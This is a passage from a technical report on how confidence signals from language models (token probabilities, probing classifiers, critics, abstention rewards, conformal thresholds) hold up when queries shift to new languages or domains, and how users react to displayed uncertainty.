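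| BASC with a classifier | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Three of the signals require no preparation, so changing the question set barely affected their values. Both versions of BASC got worse. On mathematics, rescaled token probabilities were worse than the raw ones because token probability and agreement were related differently in the two sets. The classifier was less affected and still beat the other signals that need only one answer.

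BASC also did well across languages. Zollo and colleagues split mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then prepared BASC on one group and tested it on the other. ECE was 0.045 for 100 samples, 0.076 with the classifier and 0.135 for token probabilities. Mathematics is a favourable case because the correct answer is the same in every language.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

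To build most classifiers of this kind, a developer collects the model's activations for answers labelled right or wrong and fits a simple statistical model to separate them. This requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, but almost no extra computing afterwards, since the model produces the activations anyway.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested such classifiers on computer programs, where automatic tests can establish which answers are correct. Two models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, each wrote up to ten solutions per problem in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers trained a classifier on one programming language and tested it on another, always with new problems. They compared it with the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own program. The average AUROC values were:

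| Model and signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, classifier | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, classifier | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The classifier's lead shrank from 0.119 to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.163 to almost nothing for gpt-oss. The probability of "yes" barely moved.

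The main reason seems to be that the classifiers had largely learned to recognise hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a classifier that read the model's state before it had written any code scored 0.891 in the language it was trained on, about the same as the 0.886 for one that read the finished program. When the task was to rank solutions to the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. A classifier that a tax company trains in the United States could learn that answers about trusts are often wrong and answers about filing dates are usually right. It would then fail to flag an answer that gave a Canadian customer the American filing date.

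Performance fell more when the change was bigger. Campos and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether the model's verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, a classifier trained on competition-style puzzles had an AUROC of 0.699 on similar puzzles but 0.480, slightly worse than chance, on practical programming tasks.

A classifier can hold up better in a new segment if it uses only part of the model's activations. Campos and colleagues looked for the part that controls the verdict by copying parts of the activations from one problem to another and checking whether the verdict changed too. When predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right, a classifier limited to that part scored 0.03 lower in a new programming language, while the ordinary classifier scored 0.09 lower. The method had no clear advantage for gpt-oss.

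In the same study, one measure of agreement predicted success poorly. EigenScore measures how widely the activations spread across several solutions to a problem. Averaged over the three programming languages, it predicted whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem with an AUROC of 0.528, compared with 0.774 for the probability of "yes". But EigenScore doesn't check whether the programs do the same thing, so this result is little evidence of how well comparing the answers themselves would work. The study also didn't measure calibration for any of the signals.

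### From appliances to electronics

When a model estimates a quantity such as a price, it can be wrong by a little or a lot. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate prices from descriptions of 16,082 household appliances. The reward shrank as the error grew. In one version, an error of $7.50 received about 75% of the maximum reward and an error of $30 received almost nothing. This form of training uses a second model, the *critic*, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. The critic is normally not used after training, but Dhaliwal and colleagues kept it and used its prediction as the confidence score.

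They then tested the system on 4,000 electronics products. Their measure of ranking, AUSE, removes the least confident estimates step by step and tracks the average error of the rest. It compares that curve with the one from removing the worst estimates first. Zero is a perfect ranking, and larger errors push the value up. For the 8-billion-parameter model with the reward described above, the values were:

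| Signal | Appliances | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 9.75 | 10.25 |
| Confidence stated with the price | 8.36 | 17.85 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 8.78 | 12.06 |
| Critic | 2.52 | 3.66 |

The average price error also rose, from about $13.60 to $15.80, which accounts for some of the increases. The critic remained much better than the other signals, unlike the classifiers in the code study. Its AUSE on electronics was between 3.5 and 4.3 across both model sizes and two reward designs, while every other signal had an AUSE of at least 10. Part of the critic's success may come from a simple pattern that holds in both categories, such as larger errors on expensive products. Such a pattern would still help in deciding which estimates to check, but it might not apply to answers in words.

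In a second test, models trained on English meal descriptions estimated carbohydrates from descriptions in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. For the same model size and reward, the critic's AUSE rose from 2.58 to 5.76, but the average error also more than doubled, so the ranking held up relative to the size of the errors. Running the critic added 2.4% to the response time. Training it is more demanding and requires access to the model and thousands of examples with known values. AUSE measures only ranking, so these results do not show whether the critic's confidence is calibrated in either segment.

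### Rewarding "I don't know"

An uncertainty signal is of little use if the model answers anyway, and fine-tuning for a narrow task can encourage that. One of Dhaliwal and colleagues' comparison models, fine-tuned on worked examples of carbohydrate estimates, treated 73% of 500 unrelated requests as meals, including a request for a limerick, which it estimated to contain 23.53 grams of carbohydrates.

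Training can instead make declining worthwhile. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward $r$ for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $2p-1$, so answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 65% confident. With $r = -0.5$, the break-even point is 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, and neither of the two models tested ever declined.

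On medical exam questions, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters originally got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with $r = 0.3$, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, and declined the rest. Training therefore removed about 20 correct answers and about 22 wrong ones per 100 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs relative to a review. If a wrong answer again costs as much as five reviews, using the original model costs the equivalent of 62 more reviews per 100 questions than reviewing everything, while using the trained model saves about seven.

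IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model declined every question under the same reward. Its original accuracy was 47%, well below the 65% it needed. At that accuracy, a model that cannot separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong scores best by never answering. A reward that suits the home segment could also lead a model to decline every question if it is trained for a segment where it is less accurate.

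On open-ended mathematics, Granite at first almost never answered "I don't know", so the reward had nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then declined 39% of the questions, but only 57% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 66% for the version that never declined. The abstentions were therefore poorly targeted. The test sets had only about 100 questions, and Jha and colleagues did not test the trained models in a new subject or language.

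Prompts can offer similar incentives without any training. The I-CALM prompt, by Zong and colleagues, asks for a confidence figure, announces a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". After each abstention, the researchers demanded a best guess, which showed how many correct answers the model had held back. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, GPT-5 mini had these results:

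| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 53% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 19% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 18% |

I-CALM reduced errors while losing far fewer correct answers than permission alone did. For this model, an ordinary threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM, but I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3. Permission alone also has unpredictable effects, since Llama 3 declined 99.8% of the questions when given it.

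The model evidently does not calculate the payoffs. When declining earned 0.4, it should have answered only if it was at least 70% likely to be correct, but only 64.5% of its answers were correct. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. To maximise its payoff, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, yet about 42% of its answers were wrong, as before. A company can use announced payoffs to make a model more or less cautious, but has to measure the result.

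Some evidence suggests that the I-CALM prompt transfers. It targeted abstention better than simpler payoff prompts in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, and it reduced errors more on obscure facts than on well-known ones. That is encouraging for segments with little training text, but the comparisons do not cover a change of language.

### The signals compared

If a company has queries from the new segment but no labelled answers, BASC with a classifier is probably the best of the low-compute options, provided the company prepares it again on those queries. Agreement among samples is better where answers are valuable enough to justify drawing many of them. A classifier trained on labelled answers from the home segment is a poor choice until someone has tested it in the new one. A dash in the table means that none of these studies reports a result under shift.

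| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Calibration under shift | Discrimination under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Output probabilities | Almost none | ECE 0.10 on mathematics, 0.29 on factual questions | AUSE 10.25 on electronics prices |
| Probability of "yes" to a self-check | Output probabilities | One short pass | — | AUROC 0.69–0.76 in a new programming language |
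| Stated confidence, untrained | Text only | A few tokens or a second response | ECE 0.14 on mathematics, 0.40 on factual questions | AUROC 0.58–0.76 on three question sets |
| Stated confidence, trained | Model weights and questions with checkable answers | A few tokens | ECE 0.03–0.11 on GPQA and TriviaQA, 0.30–0.40 on SimpleQA | AUROC 0.59–0.86 on the same sets |
| Agreement among 100 samples | Text only | 99 more responses | ECE 0.04 on mathematics, 0.14 on factual questions | — |
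| Semantic entropy | Text and a model that compares meanings | Several more responses | — | — |
| BASC with a classifier | Activations and unlabelled queries | Almost none, after about 800 responses in preparation | ECE 0.08 across languages, 0.10–0.16 across question sets | — |
| Classifier trained on labelled answers | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none | — | AUROC 0.69–0.79 in a new programming language, with most of its lead gone |
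| Critic | Model weights and examples with known values | 2.4% more time | — | AUSE 3.5–4.3 on electronics prices |

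## Why a threshold set in one segment fails in another, and how to reset it

A company usually sets a confidence threshold to meet a target, such as 95% accuracy among the answers it accepts. The threshold is only sure to meet that target if new queries resemble the ones used to choose it. Queries from a new segment often don't, which is why a threshold chosen for 95% accuracy in English gave only 90% in Tamil. The most dependable fix is to choose a new threshold using labelled queries from the new segment, usually several hundred. Methods that need no new labels can help, but they offer weaker guarantees or none.

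### Why good calibration is not enough

A threshold can miss its target in a new segment even if the system stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose a system accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the target is for 95% of accepted answers to be correct. In the home segment, half of the accepted answers have a confidence of 0.99 and half have 0.93, so 96% are correct. In the new segment, only a fifth have 0.99 and the rest have 0.93, so accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.93 = 94.2%, below the target. A threshold derived from the costs of errors and reviews avoids this problem because it needs only accurate confidence for each answer.

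Meeting a target for average accuracy also requires the mix of queries to stay the same. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that if the labelled and new queries were shuffled together, no one could tell which were which. A random sample of a company's recent traffic roughly satisfies it, but a sample of American tax questions doesn't when the new queries come from Canadian customers.

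### Choosing a threshold from a sample

The obvious way to choose a threshold often fails even when the segment stays the same. A team takes a labelled sample and picks the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers are correct, which Brom calls the *point rule*. The true accuracy at that threshold is probably close to 95%, but because of chance in the sample, it falls slightly below that target about half the time.

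A safer rule demands evidence that accuracy exceeds the target. Suppose the true accuracy among accepted answers were exactly 95%. The chance that $n$ of them are all correct is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So 59 accepted answers without an error certify 95% accuracy at 95% statistical confidence. If one answer is wrong, the chance of seeing at most one error has to be below 5%:

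$$0.95^n + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{\,n-1} \le 0.05,$$

which first holds at $n = 93$. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column shows how often a system would pass if its true accuracy were 97%.

| Accepted answers checked | Errors allowed | Accuracy needed in the sample | Chance that a 97% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 98.9% | 23% |
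| 124 | 2 | 98.4% | 28% |
| 500 | 16 | 96.8% | 67% |

A company that labels only the minimum will therefore usually fail to certify a system that meets the target. The table counts only accepted answers, so if a threshold accepts 60% of queries, finding 59 accepted answers takes about 98 labelled queries. For a 99% target, the minimum rises from 59 accepted answers to 299.

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, applies this test to a series of thresholds. It starts with the highest threshold that accepts enough answers for a pass to be possible, then moves down one threshold at a time and stops at the first failure. The company uses the last threshold that passed, or accepts no answers if none did. It ends up with a bad threshold only if the first one whose true accuracy is too low passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

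Brom compared the two rules on Jev, the commercial decision model, and Laya, an open-weight one that he tested both as released and after fine-tuning. He treated each set of labelled items as if it were all of a company's traffic, drew thousands of random samples from it, and let each rule choose a threshold from each sample. He then checked that threshold against the whole set. In 147 of 190 such evaluations, the point rule clearly missed its target in more than 5% of samples. Learn then Test did so in none. The averages were:

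| Model | Evaluations | Point rule: samples that missed | Point rule: accepted per 1,000 | Learn then Test: samples that missed | Learn then Test: accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 29.0% | 659 | 1.2% | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 82 | 47.7% | 277 | 1.0% | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32.1% | 737 | 1.7% | 652 |

Learn then Test succeeds partly by not acting, since a sample in which no threshold passes counts as a success. This reduces coverage, most of all for the weakest model, where it falls by two thirds.

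The guarantee also protects only against bad luck in sampling. When Brom tried the thresholds on about 3,000 more items from the same dataset in each of two languages, Learn then Test failed in two of six cases. One fine-tuned version of Laya was 97.5% accurate on the original items and 96.5% on the new ones. That one-point drop made it miss a 99% target in 30% of samples.

### An English threshold in 51 other locales

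The largest test of whether a threshold transfers uses the same requests in 52 *locales*, each a language as used in a particular country. Brom chose thresholds for a 95% target on 1,000 American English requests, then applied them to 1,000 other requests in each of the 51 remaining locales. Jev met the target in eight of them and missed it in 31% to 100% of the samples in the other 43. Learn then Test did no better than the point rule because the misses came from the change of language, not from sampling.

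Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) did not show where the threshold would fail. It was 0.016 in English and between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale. The outcome depended on the *slack*, the amount by which accuracy among accepted answers exceeded the target in English. That accuracy was 96.2% against a target of 95%, which left 1.2 points of slack. Every locale where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points met the target, and every locale where it fell by 1.2 points or more missed it. The largest drop was 9.4 points, and the worst-affected languages included Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

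The threshold accepted more than 99% of the English requests because Jev already exceeded 95% accuracy with little filtering. The test is therefore weak evidence about stricter thresholds, which reject more answers and might adapt better. A company that needs 95% accuracy could also aim for 98% in its original segment, but without labels from the new segment it can't know how far accuracy will fall there.

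Thresholds sometimes transfer between languages. A version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese requests met the English-set target in European Portuguese, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, while the released version met it only in Japanese. Japanese and Chinese are not obviously closer to English than German or Dutch, so apparent similarity to English is a poor guide to where a threshold will hold.

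Setting the threshold separately in each locale helped, but many locales still missed the target. With 1,000 labelled requests per locale, Learn then Test met the target for the released Laya in 35 of 51 locales, compared with three for the point rule, but it typically accepted only 45 requests per 1,000. For the fine-tuned version, it met the target in 20 locales and typically accepted 752 requests per 1,000. Brom judged each locale on a single set of 1,000 requests, so some failures may reflect chance differences between the requests used to set the threshold and those used to test it.

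### Typing errors

A threshold can fail in a new segment even when the language and subject stay the same. Brom added typing errors to 10% of the words in each request, swapped some neighbouring words, and removed punctuation, capitals and accents. Jev's accuracy on the English requests fell from 96.1% to 94.8%, and a 95% threshold chosen on clean text missed its target in 75% of samples. The fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and its threshold missed the target in 97% of samples.

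A single typing error could also change answers that the model gave with high confidence. Brom searched for the most damaging typing error in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and that one error changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. The median confidence in those decisions had been 0.9999. In English, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the classification from a weather query to a request to play music. Random errors do much less harm than ones found by a search, but the result shows that a confidence of 0.9999 is weak evidence that a slightly different wording would get the same answer.

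Customers who write in a second language or type on a phone may make more such errors than the people who wrote a company's test set, so the labelled sample should consist of real, uncorrected messages. Adding errors to half of the training examples recovered about half of the accuracy that Laya lost to noise in Portuguese, with no measurable loss on clean text.

### When the queries keep changing

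A new segment's queries usually arrive gradually and may keep changing after launch. Brom simulated this *drift* with streams of 9,000 requests that changed partway through. In one type of stream, five topics appeared that were missing from Laya's training. In another, the language changed from Portuguese to English. In the third, the correct labels for two pairs of requests swapped, just as the right answer to a question can differ between countries. People labelled every request that the system held back, plus a random 5% of those it accepted.

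The table shows how often accuracy among accepted answers was below 95% in the blocks of 500 requests after the change.

| Response to the change | New topics | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| Retrain when the labels show a drop | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Reset the threshold every 500 requests | 37% | 0% | 21% |

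Resetting the threshold with Learn then Test worked best of these and required no retraining, but it required more reviews. People labelled 302 of every 1,000 requests in the streams with new topics and 572 in those with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the system that retrained when it detected a drop. Even so, more than a third of the blocks with new topics were below target.

In the test Brom had planned in advance, that drop-triggered retraining did not beat retraining on a fixed schedule, the best alternative from his trial runs. The advantage of resetting the threshold is somewhat less certain because it emerged from later comparisons. Re-estimating accuracy at each level of confidence while quickly discounting old labels worked about as well, leaving 26% of blocks below target with new topics and 22% with swapped labels.

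The change of language barely affected this model, and scheduled retraining left more blocks below target than doing nothing. A visible change in the queries is therefore a reason to collect labels, but not enough reason to retrain.

### Rescaling confidence with one number

The simplest way to correct confidence for a new segment is temperature scaling. If a model gives option $j$ the score $z_j$, its adjusted probability is

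$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With two options that score 3 and 0, the model's confidence is 95% at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$. To fit $T$, software tries different values on labelled examples and keeps the one that gives the correct options the highest probability overall, measured by the average logarithm.

Temperature scaling can work very well when a model's confidence is off by a similar amount everywhere. One version of Laya was underconfident in English, and Brom reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.232 to 0.022 with a temperature of 0.40, fitted on 1,000 labelled requests. In the 14-language study, temperature scaling needed more than 50 labelled items per language to help.

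Temperature scaling does not guarantee calibration, and because it adjusts every confidence score with the same number, it cannot correct overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. After scaling, another version of Laya had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 across all Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, but probably not enough to explain this gap.

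Temperature scaling also does little for a threshold that a team chooses by counting correct answers, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged when there are two options and changes it only slightly when there are more. For the fine-tuned Laya and a 99% target, one counting rule accepted 883 requests per 1,000 with scaling and 882 without. Jev cannot benefit at all, because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals and about three quarters of its answers therefore give one option exactly 1.00, which scaling cannot change.

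### Recalibrating from unlabelled queries

A new segment often supplies queries long before anyone has labelled them. In 2024, Li and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, from 20 unlabelled queries, how reliable the main model would be on similar queries. They aimed to correct errors in individual subjects that had been hidden by pooling subjects for calibration.

This *few-shot recalibrator* is a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 artificial segments. Each segment mixed labelled questions from many subjects in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. Given 20 of a segment's questions, the recalibrator learned to predict the main model's true accuracy among answers above each of ten confidence thresholds. Training penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates. For a new segment, the company supplies 20 queries and picks the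 threshold at which predicted accuracy reaches its target.

With Google's PaLM 2 model and a 90% target, the results on exam questions were:

| How the threshold was set | Segments that met the target | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold from all subjects together | 64% | 88% |
| 20 labelled queries from the segment | 47% | 86% |
| Recalibrator with 20 unlabelled queries | 85% | 80% |

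Using twenty labels gave worse results than using none because twenty are far too few to measure accuracy directly. The recalibrator can instead identify the subject and apply what it learned about the main model's accuracy on that subject. It also reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.053, while a single temperature fitted on all subjects made no difference.

The method doesn't guarantee that a segment will meet the target, and 15% of segments still missed it. The exam segments were new mixtures of familiar subjects. On a second dataset, where Li and colleagues excluded ten combinations of language and genre from training, 74% of segments met the target, compared with 63% for a single pooled threshold. A segment unlike anything in the recalibrator's training would be harder. A recalibrator trained only on American tax questions might classify Canadian ones as tax and predict the American accuracy.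 The method also covers only multiple-choice questions, and someone has to label a large collection from other segments first.

### Conformal prediction and how to reweight it

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct answer. It first gives each labelled example a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means the model did badly on that question.

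Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. If a new query is exchangeable with them, its score is equally likely to take any of ten places in the order, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth score, 0.60. The set should contain every option that scores 0.60 or less, that is, those with a probability of at least 0.40. For a query whose three options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains only the first.

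If a company accepts answers when the set has one option and sends the rest to a reviewer, fewer than 80% of the accepted answers may be correct, because the 80% guarantee applies to all queries together.

In a harder segment, new queries tend to have higher scores than the old examples, so the sets miss the correct answer too often. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, correct for this by giving more weight to home examples that resemble the new queries. The method has four steps:

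1. An embedding model turns the home examples and a batch of unlabelled new queries into lists of numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
3. Each home example gets a weight equal to the odds that it came from the new group, adjusted for the sizes of the groups. With groups of equal size, an example that looks 75% likely to be new has a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.
4. The method finds the cut-off score again using these weights, and adds one extra weight, as large as the largest, for the unknown score of the new query.

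Suppose the three highest-scoring examples above each have a weight of 3 and the other six each have a weight of 1. With the extra weight of 3, the total is 18, and 80% of that is 14.4. The running total of the weights, starting from the lowest score, is 12 at a score of 0.60 and 15 at 0.90, so the new cut-off is 0.90. The set now contains every option with a probability of at least 0.10. All three options qualify, so the query goes to a reviewer.

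Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, most of them from older families such as Llama 2, on questions from 17 subjects. They treated each subject in turn as the home segment and each of the others as the new one, and aimed for 90% coverage. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed the target in more than half of the 272 pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

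The guarantee is the target minus a gap, which depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the home examples and the new queries. Measuring that gap requires labels from the new segment. The method is likely to fail where a question looks familiar but has a different correct answer. For example, a request for help replacing a plug reads much the same in Queensland as elsewhere, so the home examples would look highly relevant and the weights would not reveal the problem.

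### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If a company can tell which group a query belongs to, it can set a threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They allowed errors in at most 10% of accepted answers and used the same kind of binomial test as Learn then Test. The labelled sample had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard.

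With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds reduced those figures to 0%, 0% and 11%. The researchers had sorted questions by each model's own confidence, which could exaggerate the effect, so they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from a different model. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

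Testing many groups at once raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the allowed 5% risk by the number of groups. Their full method also arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all customers, then a country, then a product within it. The system first checks a query against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the query fails or the group has no threshold, the system tries the next group up.

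When the mix of questions did not change, this hierarchy kept Qwen and Llama within the limit in all 500 trials. But Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 48%, and its error rate fell to 1.8% when 10% was allowed, so a company would be paying for many reviews that its own target did not require. Strictly, the formal guarantee applies only to a version that uses separate labelled examples at each level, which lowered coverage by up to about five more points in the tests.

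### When the evidence is too thin to certify anything

A method with a guarantee has to accept nothing when it has too few labels. Salem and colleagues measured how many Llama needed when they moved from a difficult exam covering many subjects to the science questions. The figures show coverage at a 10% error limit:

| Labelled questions from the new segment | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
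| New labels alone | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| New and home labels together | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

For one model, the home segment's threshold alone accepted 29% of the questions, so moving from a harder segment to an easier one lost most of the possible coverage. For the other two models, it accepted none. Adding labels from the home segment increased coverage only when labels from the new segment were very scarce. Adding them also weakens the guarantee, because most of the evidence then comes from queries in a different segment.

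Splitting customers into small groups quickly causes the same problem. Brom set a separate threshold for each of 59 types of request, with about 17 labelled examples per type, and the bounded rule he tested for a 99% target accepted nothing.

More labels don't help if the model lacks the necessary information. Brom asked Jev and Laya to rate political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness from the wording alone. No threshold reached 90% accuracy, and only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were correct. When the question was only whether a claim was on the true or the false side of the scale, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were correct. In a difficult segment, a company may likewise be able to automate a coarse decision, such as which team should handle a query, when it cannot safely automate the answer.

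### When only the prompt changes

Companies often rewrite a model's instructions when they enter a new segment, and this alone can make a threshold invalid. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen under one prompt, then asked the same questions with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Errors among accepted answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold reduced them to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A prompt in formal academic language made almost no difference, so the size of a wording change does not reliably predict its effect.

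The labelled queries from each segment are therefore worth keeping, because a team can rerun them after every change to the prompt and, by the same reasoning, to the model or the documents it retrieves. The labels have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of them at random, the method became so cautious that coverage fell from 85% to 9%. Consistent mistakes could be more dangerous than random ones. If the people labelling Canadian answers judge them by American rules, a threshold will pass the test even though it lets through answers that are wrong in Canada.

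## How users respond when a model says it is unsure

A company can show customers an uncertain answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Software can withhold answers by applying a threshold the same way every time, but a warning relies on the customer to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. In experiments, people accept far fewer wrong answers when those answers carry warnings. Warnings are much less effective when they are placed according to the model's own uncertainty, and the same wording can have a weaker effect in another language.

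*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. A warning can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a drop in the share of answers people accept does not show that the warning helped.

### What users infer from an ordinary answer

Without a warning, people are poor at judging from the text alone whether a model's answer is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 participants and three models that are now old. Participants read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The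 participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

In a second experiment, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with each level of stated certainty and with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help them spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. A customer may therefore trust a long answer about the wrong country's tax rule more than a short one.

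Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This result is simulated, since no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. It also depends on the model's internal probabilities tracking accuracy, which a company cannot assume in a new segment.

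### Where the hedge falls

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If every answer carries the line "AI can make mistakes", an answer with that line has a 20% chance of being wrong, exactly as it had without it. Now suppose the assistant hedges on only 25 answers, 15 of them wrong. A hedged answer then has a 60% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 7%. By checking just the 25 hedged answers, a user finds 15 of the 20 errors. In general,

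$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}.$$

The last factor is 1 for the disclaimer on every answer, so the odds of an error stay at 1 to 4. The factor is (15/20)/(10/80) = 6 for the selective hedge, which raises the odds to 6 to 4.

A notice that appears only on answers about Quebec marks them as riskier than answers about Ontario. But a customer who asks only about Quebec sees the notice every time, so they can't use it to tell which answers to check.

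*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how much the placement of hedges matters. Its 210 participants read recorded sessions in which a person told an AI model which puzzle pieces to place. Participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

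| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

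The exact description helped without any hedge, because participants could compare the piece with the one they had asked for. A tax assistant could do something similar by starting an answer with "Under US federal rules". A Canadian user could then notice the mismatch, even if the system's confidence was high.

Poelitz and colleagues could produce the best-placed hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. The realistic version relied on the model's own uncertainty about which piece the person meant, and it hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the odds of an error were only about 1.3 times as high for a hedged move as for moves overall. On the 13 correct moves, acceptance fell from 87% with the description alone to 49% with the hedge. On the 29 wrong moves, it fell from 57% to 41%. The second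 drop was not statistically significant and the researchers did not test the first, so it is plausible but not established that these hedges did harm.

Another of their tests suggests that such hedges will miss errors where the model mistakes a look-alike for the right answer. When they added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. It often moved its confidence to a look-alike instead of spreading it over several candidates. A neighbouring country's rule may mislead a model in the same way.

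### Percentages, highlighted words and reasons

A company also has to choose how to display the warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 American graduates, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with a model's help. The model was wrong on four of the questions, and participants could follow its links or search the web. The model's answers were worded the same in every group.

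| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A percentage for each step of the argument | 67% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often, possibly because the unmarked words looked safe by comparison.

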